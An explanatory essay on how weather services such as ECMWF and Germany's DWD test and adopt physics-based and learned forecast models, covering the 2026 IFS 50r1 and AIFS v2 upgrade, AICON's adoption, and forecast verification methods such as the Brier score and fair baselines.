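# Weather forecasting as a precedent for qualifying learned systems in medicine, aviation and frontier AI

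## How does a weather service decide that a new model can be relied on?

Weather services forecast with computer models of the atmosphere, which they often replace. Before each replacement, someone has to decide whether the new model is good enough for flood warnings, ship routing and daily radio forecasts. A system's qualification is the evidence and decisions that lead an organisation to rely on it for a stated use. Meteorologists have had unusually regular practice at qualifying models because they can check their forecasts against each day's weather.

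Since 2025, weather services have also put learned systems through this process, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules people wrote. Hospitals, aviation authorities and the companies that release frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) also have to decide when to rely on learned systems, and may be able to borrow from the weather services.

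### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Observations don't cover the whole atmosphere, since weather stations cluster on populated land and are absent from most of the ocean. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies global forecasts to its member states' weather services and many other users. It fills the gaps by combining observations from satellites, stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Meteorologists call the resulting best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time the analysis.

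A model then produces a forecast from the analysis. A physics-based model does this by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and each new version is called a "cycle" and has a number such as 50r1.

A learned model does not use the physical equations. It trains by advancing the atmosphere from one past analysis to the next, then forecasts by running on its own output (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead (slides accompanying Sleigh, *Model cycle updates*, 2026). Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Learned models are attractive for their speed and, increasingly, their accuracy. ECMWF's *2025 forecast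 evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports AIFS errors 5 to 15% below those of the IFS for most variables in the medium range.

A learned model of this sort still needs past analyses to train on and a new one to start each forecast from, and at ECMWF the physics-based system produces the analysis. That dependence shaped the whole 2026 upgrade.

Physics-based and learned models both produce guidance, which forecasters use to prepare the official forecast. Ocean News' *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reported that NOAA, the American agency that includes the National Weather Service, described its learned global models as a source of guidance for forecasters. In Britain, physics-based models still underpin both the forecast and the severe weather warnings, and the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* presents learned models as a complement to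 them.

AIFS became operational in February 2025 in its "Single" version, which gives one forecast per run. An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed later that year. It gives 51 slightly different forecasts, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. "Operational" means that a model runs on schedule and its users may rely on it. Florian Pappenberger, then ECMWF's director of forecasts, said the term meant openly available and supported around the clock.

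### How ECMWF tests a new cycle

*The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS* (Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues, 2018) explains the routine to ECMWF's scientific advisers. The paper predates AIFS and covers the physics-based model, but ECMWF took cycle 50r1 through the same named phases (alpha, beta and release candidate).

A full rehearsal at operational resolution takes so much computing time that ECMWF can manage only one or two a year. Scientists therefore first test each proposed change in a coarser version of the model, comparing it with a control run that lacks the change, over a recent summer and a recent winter. This catches changes that do harm on their own. Coordinators then merge the changes, perhaps a hundred of them, into ten packages or fewer, because two improvements can interfere with each other when they run together. The whole cycle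 runs at full resolution only later. Buizza and colleagues acknowledge that some faults appear only at that stage, when it is hard to tell which of a hundred changes is to blame.

The comparisons take months, partly because computer time is limited and partly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Even a trivial numerical change makes some forecasts better and others worse. According to Buizza and colleagues, it can take six months of forecasts to distinguish a real change of half a percent from chance. Standard tests in the later stages therefore cover three months of summer and three of winter.

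In the beta phase, the candidate model leaves the research department. Technicians first make sure that the production version reproduces the research version bit for bit, which catches any errors introduced in the handover. The candidate then runs in parallel with the current model, working live from the same incoming observations, before anyone relies on it. A close counterpart in medicine is the silent trial, in which a system works on patients' live data but its output does not affect their care.

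In the final phase, called the release-candidate phase, ECMWF freezes the system, forbids any change that would alter its results, and gives users access to all the output. Buizza and colleagues say this phase normally lasts one month, or three months for changes with a high impact on users.

### The upgrade of 12 May 2026

Cycle 50r1 was an unusually large change, with a new ocean and sea-ice model, a closer exchange between ocean and atmosphere in the analysis, and a different treatment of showers. ECMWF announced it on 10 September 2025 and declared it ready for implementation the same month.

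ECMWF (2025) gave users eight months' notice that it would stop producing a separate "control" forecast and give that name to the former high-resolution forecast. Users whose software depends on the old forecast, such as a flood agency with a script that looks for its file, need to know well before the change.

The schedule for switching to the new model slipped several times. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) gave early 2026 as the expected date. ECMWF's *Data Support News* (2025) put the start of the release-candidate phase in late January, but it began on 19 February, and the switch was then due in late April. The switch later moved to 12 May. The old model kept producing forecasts throughout. Delay does little harm when the existing system is good and stays in service, and much of the patience in this process depends on that.

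During the release-candidate phase, ECMWF produced forecasts from both physics-based models in parallel and sent the new model's output to anyone who asked. In *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026), ECMWF told users not to redistribute the test products, use them in operations or post them on social media. Without such a rule, people would start to depend on a model that ECMWF had not yet accepted.

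ECMWF wanted users to look for faults that its own scientists could not see because they were in users' systems. File names and several data streams had changed. ECMWF required every real-time user to test, and gave those with access to the test system a "Ready to Migrate" switch to confirm that their feeds worked (ECMWF, 2026). If a user never set the switch, ECMWF made the unavoidable changes to that user's feed and launched on the planned day. ECMWF (2026) reported positive feedback from the testing period, though in a press release for the launch.

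AIFS v2, the new learned model, entered its release-candidate phase later, on 14 April. Users had four weeks with it, compared with almost twelve with the new physics-based model.

### What the scores showed

Meteorologists verify forecasts by systematically comparing them with the record of what later happened, called the ground truth. By the spring of 2026, ECMWF had extensive verification results and ground truth records.

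*IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reported mixed but on balance positive results for the physics-based model. The ensemble's forecasts of near-ground temperature, near-ground humidity and cloud cover improved by 1 to 5%, except that near-ground temperature in the tropics got worse by about as much. Forecasts of near-surface wind speed and precipitation were 1 to 3% worse. The new cycle was better at forecasting moderate and heavy rain but worse at drizzle, which it forecast too often. Chevallier and colleagues also examined individual cases from the parallel run, including Storm Harry in January and a snowstorm in the United States in late February, because a seasonal average can hide odd behaviour in a storm.

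AIFS v1 did worse when it started from the new cycle's analysis, so ECMWF could not leave it unchanged. ECMWF trained v2 partly on early data from the new cycle, then scored it on two forecasts a day from 1 January to 31 March 2026 (180 starting times), at ranges of one to ten days. The live test stream for v2 did not yet exist in those months, so the forecasts came from research runs that started from the parallel system's analyses. Learned models take little enough compute that a service can run one through a past season instead of waiting for the next.

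ECMWF compared AIFS v2 with v1.1 in two ways. The first comparison, ECMWF's *Scorecard*, started v2 from the new analysis and v1.1 from the old one, which is roughly the change a user would notice on the day of the switch. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as mostly an improvement over the first five days. The forecasts were also less blurred, but had slightly larger errors on the usual measures. The clear failure was in the Arctic, where errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by as much as 30%. The second comparison started both versions from the new analysis, and v2 was clearly better. This comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to upgrade AIFS, because the analysis was going to change anyway.

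The 30% figure needs some care because each version's forecasts were scored against the analysis that version had started from, so the two versions were not judged against the same reference. Buizza and colleagues had warned in 2018 that such scores can mislead when the analysis itself changes, and that a service should then also check against observations. Chantry and colleagues did so, and the losses near the surface were less evident. They do not dismiss the Arctic result, though, and say that v2 had not fully learnt how the new cycle treats snow on sea ice. One reason is probably that v2 had seen only one month of Arctic winter under the new system. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the early data covered mid-May to September and December 2024.

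ECMWF knew before the switch that its learned model would be worse in one region, knew roughly why, and went ahead. Its rules allow this. Buizza and colleagues list three grounds for accepting a new cycle: better forecasts, a more realistic simulation, or new products for users. They call the decision "a judgement call", expect some scores to fall with each upgrade, and think development would stagnate if none were allowed to. Chantry and colleagues similarly argued that v2 added new variables, was more physically consistent, and was better than keeping v1. Their argument seems sound, but it included no pass mark, and the same people built the model, scored it and made the case for it. This is tolerable because the scorecards and forecasts are public, and outsiders can check the forecasts against the weather. However, the published scorecards for v2 cover only one northern winter, while the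 routine for the physics-based model also includes a summer.

### The switch and after

Both systems changed over with the 06 UTC run on 12 May, as ECMWF had announced in *Confirmation* (2026). Because they changed in the same run, no AIFS forecast had to start from an analysis that its version could not handle. ECMWF also stopped running several experimental learned models developed elsewhere, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather.

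A weather service keeps looking for faults after it switches to a new model. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) records that ECMWF updated its public lists of known problems, one for each model, with the release. Its evaluators still look for what they call strange behaviours in AIFS, and have found problems in the earlier ensemble such as snowfall where there should have been none. The lists record faults that months of testing missed, so that forecasters know when to distrust the guidance.

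Sleigh tentatively scheduled version 3 of both AIFS models for the last quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether version 3 went live before the year ended. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a notice of 4 December, refers to AIFS ENS as the operational ensemble without giving a version. It announces a separate learned model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which ECMWF runs only experimentally.

ECMWF kept five whole years, 2007 to 2011, out of that experimental model's training data to test it on, because it judged that a single year of forecasts could not show whether the model was any good. Skill at four or five weeks comes largely from a few slow disturbances of the tropics and the upper atmosphere, which occur only a few times a year. Even in meteorology, then, the observations needed to test a model can be scarce. For next-day temperature forecasts they are close to ideal, because they arrive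 within a day from all over the world and the forecast does not affect the temperature.

Other fields might copy three practices from weather forecasting: checking forecasts against what happened, running a new model in parallel before anyone relies on it, and having forecasters oversee the model and treat its output as guidance. A doctor, though, may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and if the treatment worked, may never learn. Which of the three practices would still work without the ready supply of outcomes that weather forecasters have?

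## How does checking past forecasts show that a model is good?

Checking a past forecast against the weather that followed is a test that the model could have failed. *Forecast verification*, by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) working group JWGFVR, compares a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until someone looks at the outcome. A model that runs twice a day goes through more than 700 of these tests a year at every place with a thermometer. The results give stronger grounds for trusting the model than reasoning about how it works, especially if it is a learned model that nobody fully understands.

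A model's record on past forecasts is evidence about next week's forecasts only to the extent that next week's weather resembles the weather already scored. The score also has to measure something that matters, and meteorologists have argued about how to choose a score since 1884.

### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, he judged whether conditions in each district would favour tornadoes over the following hours. In July he reported that more than 95% of the forecasts had been correct.

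*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) compiles the results of Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts. He forecast a tornado 100 times, of which 28 were correct and 72 were false alarms. Another 23 tornadoes occurred where he had forecast none. In the remaining 2,680 cases he correctly forecast no tornado, so 96.6% of all his forecasts were right.

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster could have done better by saying "no tornado" every time. Those forecasts would have been right 98.2% of the time.

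Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, whereas tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of all cases. The percentage of correct forecasts did not reflect this because it depended mostly on the 2,680 easy cases. A score is informative only when compared with a baseline, meaning a simple or existing method that the new one must beat.

Gilbert's own score left out the easy cases, in which no tornado was forecast and none occurred, and subtracted the hits expected by chance (about two, if Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random). It gave Finley 0.22 out of 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 55%, and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm, 2.6%, which gave 0.52. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, Peirce's score would have fallen only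 to 0.50, but Gilbert's would have dropped to 0.13. The choice between the scores depends largely on how much harm a false alarm does, which cannot be worked out from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

H. H. Clayton, who scored forecasts at an observatory near Boston, argued in 1889 that people ought to know their local climate, and that a forecast had value only when it beat what they could work out from that knowledge. Meteorologists still use the long-term average, which they call climatology, as a standard baseline.

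### Scoring a probability

Finley scored his forecasts as yes or no, but forecasters are often unsure. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a way to score forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would choose forecasts to score well rather than to say what they expected. He observed that it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather.

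To calculate the Brier score, write each forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and write the outcome as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier counted rain and no rain separately, so his own version runs up to 2.)

Suppose that over 100 days a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on 30 days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 70 days the forecaster predicts a 10% chance, and it rains on 7.

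| Stated chance | Outcome | Days | Squared error per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | wet | 24 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 80% | dry | 6 | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| 10% | wet | 7 | 0.81 | 5.67 |
| 10% | dry | 63 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| All | | 100 | | 11.10 |

The Brier score is 11.10 divided by 100, or 0.111. A baseline forecaster who gives a 31% chance of rain every day, because it rained on 31 of the 100 days, scores 0.214. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than the baseline's, here 48%.

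Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. It rained on 80% of the days given 80%, and on 31% of the days given 31%. The first forecaster's only advantage is the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Brier pointed out in 1950 that good agreement between stated and observed frequencies does not make forecasts useful if they are all near the average.

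Skill also depends on the choice of baseline. Someone who says "50%" every day scores 0.25, and the same forecasts would have a skill of 56% against that baseline. A developer who wants an impressive figure can pick a weak baseline. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, suggest requiring a system to beat the best forecast that anyone could make without skill. The 31% baseline is strict because nobody knew that figure until the 100 days were over.

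*Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), a short American note on rain forecasts, answers the question "Why square anything?" Without the square, forecasters would do better by exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and a lower score is better. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she could expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so she would do best to claim a certainty she does not have. With squared errors, she does best by saying 70%, which gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for 60% or 80% and 0.30 for 100%.

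This holds for any belief. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term depends only on the forecaster's belief, so she cannot change it. The other term is zero when she states exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. A score is proper if forecasters can optimise it, on average, only by stating what they believe. In the 100-day example, a forecaster who rounded 80% up to 100% and 10% down to 0% would sound more decisive and be right on 87 days, but her Brier score would be 0.13 and her skill would fall from 48% to 39%.

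### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Under a proper score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but an honest forecast can still be inaccurate, or accurate but useless. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three senses of "good". Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes, quality is agreement between the forecast and what happened, and value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

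Scoring mostly measures quality. A proper score also rewards consistency, because a forecaster who misstates her beliefs should expect a worse score. Murphy, quoted by Brown of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, thought that leaving out uncertainty altogether was "an extreme form of inconsistency". On that view, Finley's yes-or-no scoring left out part of what he knew.

A forecast's quality does not always match its value to the people who use it. As JWGFVR points out, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but almost worthless. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, yet may help a forecaster greatly. At an airport, where missing a fog is expensive, it may make sense to forecast fog too often and accept the false alarms.

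The value of the forecasts for the 100 days above depends on the user. Suppose a market trader can cover her stall for £10 and loses £50 of stock if it rains while the stall is uncovered. She covers it on the 30 days with an 80% chance of rain and is caught out on 7 of the others, which costs her £650. Without the forecasts, her best plan would be to cover the stall every day, for £1,000. Her neighbour has more delicate stock and would lose £200. Even a 10% chance of rain justifies paying £10 to avoid that loss, so he covers his stall every day whatever the forecast. The forecasts have a skill of 48%, and they save the first trader £350 and the second trader nothing.

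Murphy reported that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value to users is nonlinear, and that value may fall as quality rises if one measures quality too narrowly. An organisation that qualifies a model for a stated use therefore has to consider both the model's scores and what users will do with its output.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Clayton noticed in 1891 that forecasters succeed more often in settled weather, so a model tested in a calm summer may outscore a better one tested in a stormy winter. To make the comparison fair, analysts can score every model on the same days and places. Comparing the models' errors day by day then removes much of the effect of each day's difficulty, because all the models faced it.

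Scoring many places together can also make forecasts look skillful when they are not. Suppose it rains on 5% of days in a desert town and 60% of days in a coastal town. A forecaster who gives each town its own average every day does not distinguish one day from another. Yet an analyst who used the combined average of 32.5% as the baseline would give those forecasts a skill score of 34%. The analyst should use each town's own climate as its baseline.

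Matching is harder when the models come from different sources. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) examines WeatherBench 2, a widely used public benchmark. Some of its models start from ECMWF's operational analysis and are scored against it, while others start from and are scored against ERA5, a later reconstruction of past weather. Part of a difference in scores may therefore come from the reference, as with the Arctic temperatures in AIFS v2. Weather services also correct their physics-based output statistically before publishing it, so a comparison with the raw output may understate how well physics-based models perform in practice.

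Even a well-matched comparison needs a confidence interval, a range within which the true value plausibly lies. One common method is bootstrapping. The analyst draws days at random from the record, allowing repeats, until the new record is as long as the original, then recalculates the score. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the original score depended on which days were in the record. JWGFVR recommends error bounds especially for rare events. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but tornadoes occurred in only 51 cases. He predicted 55% of those, and even if all 51 were independent, the plausible range would run from roughly 40 to 70%.

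Finley's forecasts were probably not independent. Curtis, one of his critics, observed in 1887 that the area at risk of tornadoes on a given day is generally a single region, which the fixed districts divided. One outbreak could therefore produce several hits or several misses at once.

Forecasts of one storm depend on each other in the same way. A service that starts a forecast every 12 hours will make ten forecasts of Saturday's storm in the five days before it. If the model gets the disturbance from which the storm grows wrong, most of the ten may fail for that one reason, and counting them as independent failures would exaggerate the evidence. If each of ECMWF's 180 scores for AIFS v2 had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halved with each further step, the 180 would carry about as much information as 60 independent scores. A careful analyst therefore bootstraps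 whole blocks of consecutive days, so that forecasts of the same storm stay together.

A longer record of forecasts helps more than more sophisticated statistics. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations of learned models have covered one year or, at best, a few years, which is short compared with the atmosphere's slower variations. The paper makes the same criticism of physics-based models.

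The last safeguard is to finalize the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. A parallel run does this automatically, because the forecast goes out before the weather arrives. When a service tests a learned model on a past season, someone has to make sure the season was not in the training data. Even then, a team that trains twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the test season has used that season to build the model.

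The scoring rules also need to be set in advance. Clayton wanted any leeway spelled out beforehand, so that nobody's personal judgement could affect the result. Under Finley's strict rule, a tornado forecast was correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period. But his reports came from about 800 stations, too few to cover the territory, so a forecast of no tornado could be scored as correct when a tornado had occurred but gone unreported.

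Bröcker and colleagues say that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them, and that objective scores do not remove this incentive. A supplier can choose the variables, regions and months in which its model looks best and then generalise from those results. If the supplier publishes its forecasts, as ECMWF does, others can check them on different variables, regions and months.

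### Training on the verification score

Meteorologists used to score forecasts only after they were finished. Developers now train many learned models to minimize a score on past cases, so the score shapes the forecasts. This influence was a main concern at an October 2025 workshop of more than 200 specialists in Canada, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts of too much rain.

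Squared error is a common way to score forecasts, and it favours smooth ones. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal chances. A model that picks one town will be exactly right half the time. The other half, it will be wrong by 20 mm in both towns, and its squared errors will add up to 800, so its average is 400. A model that forecasts 10 mm for each town is always wrong by 10 mm in both, so its squared errors add up to 200. The second model scores better, even though its forecast cannot come true. At longer range the storm could be in more places, so the best-scoring forecast spreads the rain more thinly.

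The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, coded as 1 or 0, that average is the probability of the event. This makes the Brier score, which uses squared error, proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For a rainfall map, the average of all the possible maps is usually a blur that no real day would produce. Squared error therefore works well for scoring probabilities but badly for judging whether a single map looks like weather.

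Different scores favour different summaries of the same information. Gneiting and colleagues simulated weather outcomes and compared several forecasts, all derived from identical information. The average scored best on squared error, the median on absolute error, and a deliberately high forecast on a score that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether it is circular to train and judge a model on the same score, and whether judging it on a different one would be unfair to the model. The circularity seems limited as long as the test cases are new, because a low error on weather outside the training data is a real achievement. But training on the score makes it weaker evidence that the model does other things well. A physics-based model computes storms from equations of motion, so meteorologists could take a low error as a sign that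 it handled storms properly. A learned model can also reach a low error by blurring them. For example, Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's learned model places tropical cyclones more accurately than the physics-based one but tends to underestimate their strength.

One response is to train and judge models on probabilities instead of single values. Meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold (less than 1 mm of rain, less than 2 mm and so on). The score is proper, so a model that spreads its forecasts realistically does better than one that understates its uncertainty. Bröcker and colleagues report that newer learned ensembles show very little smoothing. But if developers calculate the score separately for each place, it does not test whether the forecasts for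 different places together form a plausible storm.

Gneiting and colleagues propose a way to compare models that forecast single values. For each model, they use past forecasts and outcomes to fit the best conversion from forecast values to probabilities, requiring only that a higher forecast never implies a lower outcome. They then score the converted forecasts. A model that is always two degrees too cold is not penalized, because the conversion removes the error.

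They fit the conversion to the same cases that they score, so it uses hindsight, and they call the result slightly optimistic. Every model gets the same help, though. On the WeatherBench 2 data, the measure for ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast was very close to the actual score of ECMWF's ensemble, which suggests that the hindsight does little harm there. Google DeepMind's GraphCast still beat the physics-based forecast on this measure, so training on squared error cannot explain its whole lead.

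### Testing whether the weather is possible

Scores do not directly test whether the predicted weather could happen. *What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of realism: closeness to what happened on each occasion, the same statistics as real weather on average, and agreement with physical law. To check the statistics, evaluators compare how much forecasts and observations vary from day to day, or how much detail they contain at each scale. A blurred forecast varies too little and contains too little detail.

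Correcting the blur can increase the squared error, as it would for the two towns. Ben-Bouallègue's colleagues at ECMWF faced this trade-off with AIFS v2. A service that wants realistic storms from a single forecast may therefore have to accept a worse headline score.

"Falsification", a term from the philosophy of science, can mean testing a forecast against physical law. The forecast fails if it contains something that established physics rules out. Researchers have disturbed a model's starting state at one spot and watched whether the disturbance spread as it would in the real atmosphere. Others have checked the part of the forecast wind that departs from the usual balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation. Running a model far beyond its normal range can also expose faults, since an unphysical model may become unstable.

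Models that generate detailed, realistic-looking fields can also produce what researchers call hallucinations, which look statistically normal but which a meteorologist can see are wrong. Standard scores usually miss these errors, and people find them by reading individual forecasts. Bröcker and colleagues give the example of rain over a desert, which skilled people typically spot by eye, and they doubt that anyone can easily turn that skill into a general set of measures.

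Passing a physical test is also weaker evidence for a learned model than for a physics-based one. If a physics-based model fails to keep a balance that its designers built in, they know they have made a mistake. A learned model can only have picked up the balance from data, so passing the test in a set of case studies does not guarantee that it will pass in an unusual storm. Bröcker and colleagues therefore want learned models to be evaluated at least as thoroughly as physics-based ones, and probably more so.

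How much physical realism a forecasting model needs is still unsettled. Ben-Bouallègue concedes that people sometimes want realism more than they need it, and that physics-based models produce artefacts too. A forecast can also obey every physical law and still put a storm in the wrong country. Someone who only wants tomorrow's temperature may reasonably choose smaller errors over realism, but a scientist using the model to study storms cannot.

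After the October workshop, researchers in an international model comparison project planned to test learned and physics-based models in the same way on a shared global dataset. According to WMO, they will combine basic scores with checks of physical consistency, extreme events and tropical cyclones, and keep training and test data apart. They also want better verification in Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, which global studies often neglect, and planned to begin publishing in June 2026. A shared test makes comparisons fairer, but Bröcker and colleagues see no clear way to standardise the data without encouraging developers to build models that fit the benchmark better than they fit the weather.

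## What happened when learned weather models went through this process?

Since 2025, several weather services have tested learned models the same way they test physics-based ones. Nobody can follow, in meteorological terms, how a learned model gets from one state of the atmosphere to the next, so the services had to judge the models by their forecasts. ECMWF, the German weather service and NOAA each put learned models into service. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) also scored a Google DeepMind model.

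### AIFS in service

From October 2023, ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day and published the forecasts. It made the model operational 16 months later, on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes errors in the trial version. The model often forecast small negative amounts of rain, forecast light rain too often, and in places forecast more convective rain (from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain.

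The developers could correct these mistakes without finding out why the network made them. They added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero. They also had the network predict convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1, so it could no longer exceed the total. After they trained the network with these limits, its rain forecasts improved substantially. Even so, the first operational version had a fault in its precipitation forecasts, and ECMWF replaced it on 27 August 2025, six months after launch.

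When the single-forecast model went live, ECMWF announced gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, and ECMWF (2025) gave the same figure for the ensemble, launched on 1 July 2025. Both figures were the largest gains on any measure, and ECMWF's annual evaluation later reported typical gains of 5 to 15%. For rain, Haiden and Chevallier put the gain at about 10%, or half a day to a day of lead time, so a five-day rain forecast from AIFS is about as good as a four-day or four-and-a-half-day forecast from the IFS.

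ECMWF presents its results each year to a committee of its member states, whose weather services use the forecasts. In October 2025 the committee agreed that AIFS led on temperature and wind near the ground, especially over Europe, and that its forecasts changed less from one run to the next. It also noted that AIFS did about as well as several other learned models, and that its skill had declined slightly over the previous 12 months. ECMWF still regards the physics-based IFS as indispensable for fine detail because it uses a 9 km grid, while AIFS uses a 31 km one.

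### An upgrade that would have broken AIFS

The most useful test of the process came from a change outside AIFS. Clare and colleagues report that errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20% when ECMWF started AIFS v1 from the analysis of the new physics-based cycle, 50r1.

AIFS v1 had not changed. It had been trained on analyses from older cycles, and the new analyses, though meant to be better estimates of the atmosphere, differed from those systematically. Such a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. A physics-based model can also perform worse when its starting data change, but it doesn't depend on having been trained on similar data.

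ECMWF found the problem early because it was already running the new cycle over past dates, as it does for every upgrade. Its scientists could therefore run the old AIFS on analyses from the new cycle. If they had treated AIFS as a finished product, its temperature forecasts would have got worse on the day of the switch, and users would have had no obvious reason to expect it.

The remedy was fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on a smaller, more relevant dataset. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS v2 on early data from the new cycle. Clare and colleagues say that starting from the new analysis no longer makes the forecasts worse, except for a small loss of accuracy in Arctic temperatures, which they expect to shrink as ECMWF collects more winter data. Their description is milder than the 30% on the public scorecard.

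The episode suggests that ECMWF has to qualify a learned model together with the system that supplies its data. AIFS v1 earned its good scores starting from a particular kind of analysis, so they were weak evidence of how the model would do after the next upgrade.

Clare and colleagues also describe a fault that hardly affected the usual scores. In AIFS v1.1, air rose and sank too strongly at the top of the atmosphere, and the model did not properly form the large tropical circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Version 2 gets this circulation right, but the correction did not directly improve its scores. The fault may never have affected a user interested only in tomorrow's temperature, but it made AIFS v1.1 a bad choice for scientists studying the circulation, who could not have learned this from its scores.

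### Germany's AICON

The German weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), began running its learned model, AICON, around the clock on 2 September 2025 under the supervision of its operators, and made it fully operational on 2 March 2026. In the six months between, DWD's forecasters compared AICON almost daily with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and with other models. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes both the model and its adoption.

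DWD had already rejected a version with better headline scores. Most developers train a learned model to run several steps ahead on its own output, which lowers its errors at longer range. DWD trained a coarse version of AICON this way, on 24 hours at a time. In a test on data from June 2025, that version had smaller errors than ICON for most variables in the upper air over the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it lost detail at scales below 1,000 km. DWD wanted to keep that detail, so it trained the final model on single three-hour steps.

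The service then scored a year of AICON forecasts, from March 2025 to February 2026, against weather stations and balloons. DWD ran the forecasts up to September retrospectively and the rest live. ICON and AICON started from the same analyses and had the same 13 km resolution, so the comparison was well matched. AICON was better for most variables near the ground in the first few days, and its lead lasted longer in summer than in winter. It was worse for surface pressure beyond about the second day. It was also worse, especially in winter, for the height of pressure levels in the upper air, which meteorologists use to follow the large-scale flow.

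Göcke and colleagues point out that part of AICON's upper-air error comes from how they scored it. AICON has only 13 vertical levels, so evaluators have to interpolate between them to reach the height of a balloon measurement. When DWD instead scored both models against its own analysis, AICON's advantage was much larger. Neither result is wrong, but a service that published only the second comparison would have made its new model look considerably better.

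DWD's forecasters also assessed AICON, mainly on its forecasts of rain, temperature, wind and pressure up to three days ahead over Germany and central Europe. They found it about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. They noticed that it tended to underestimate strong winds, exaggerated the influence of mountains on rain, and handled rain along fronts better than showers.

The forecasters' assessments are weaker evidence than the scores because they used no quantitative measure. DWD also wanted the period to build the forecasters' trust in learned models, so it may not have been the best way to find reasons to withhold that trust. Still, their complaint about smooth fields and weak extremes agreed with a separate analysis of how much detail AICON's forecasts contained at each scale.

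One of AICON's faults is that after about three days it starts to produce unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coastlines, always in the same places. The forecasters mainly examined the first three days, so they were unlikely to catch this. ECMWF saw something similar in an early version of AIFS and fixed it by giving soil moisture less weight in training. DWD is still working on a fix for AICON and can't rule out that other variables are affected.

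The forecasters' experience also concerned the consistency of successive forecasts, which ordinary accuracy scores don't measure. Each day's forecast for Saturday replaces the previous day's, and users lose confidence if it keeps changing direction. DWD measured this with a "flip-flop index", which is zero when successive forecasts move steadily towards the outcome and grows each time one moves away from it. AICON scored better than ICON for every variable, although the published figures come from April 2026, after AICON's adoption. Consistency is useful but is little evidence of accuracy, since a forecaster who gave the long-term average every day would never change the forecast.

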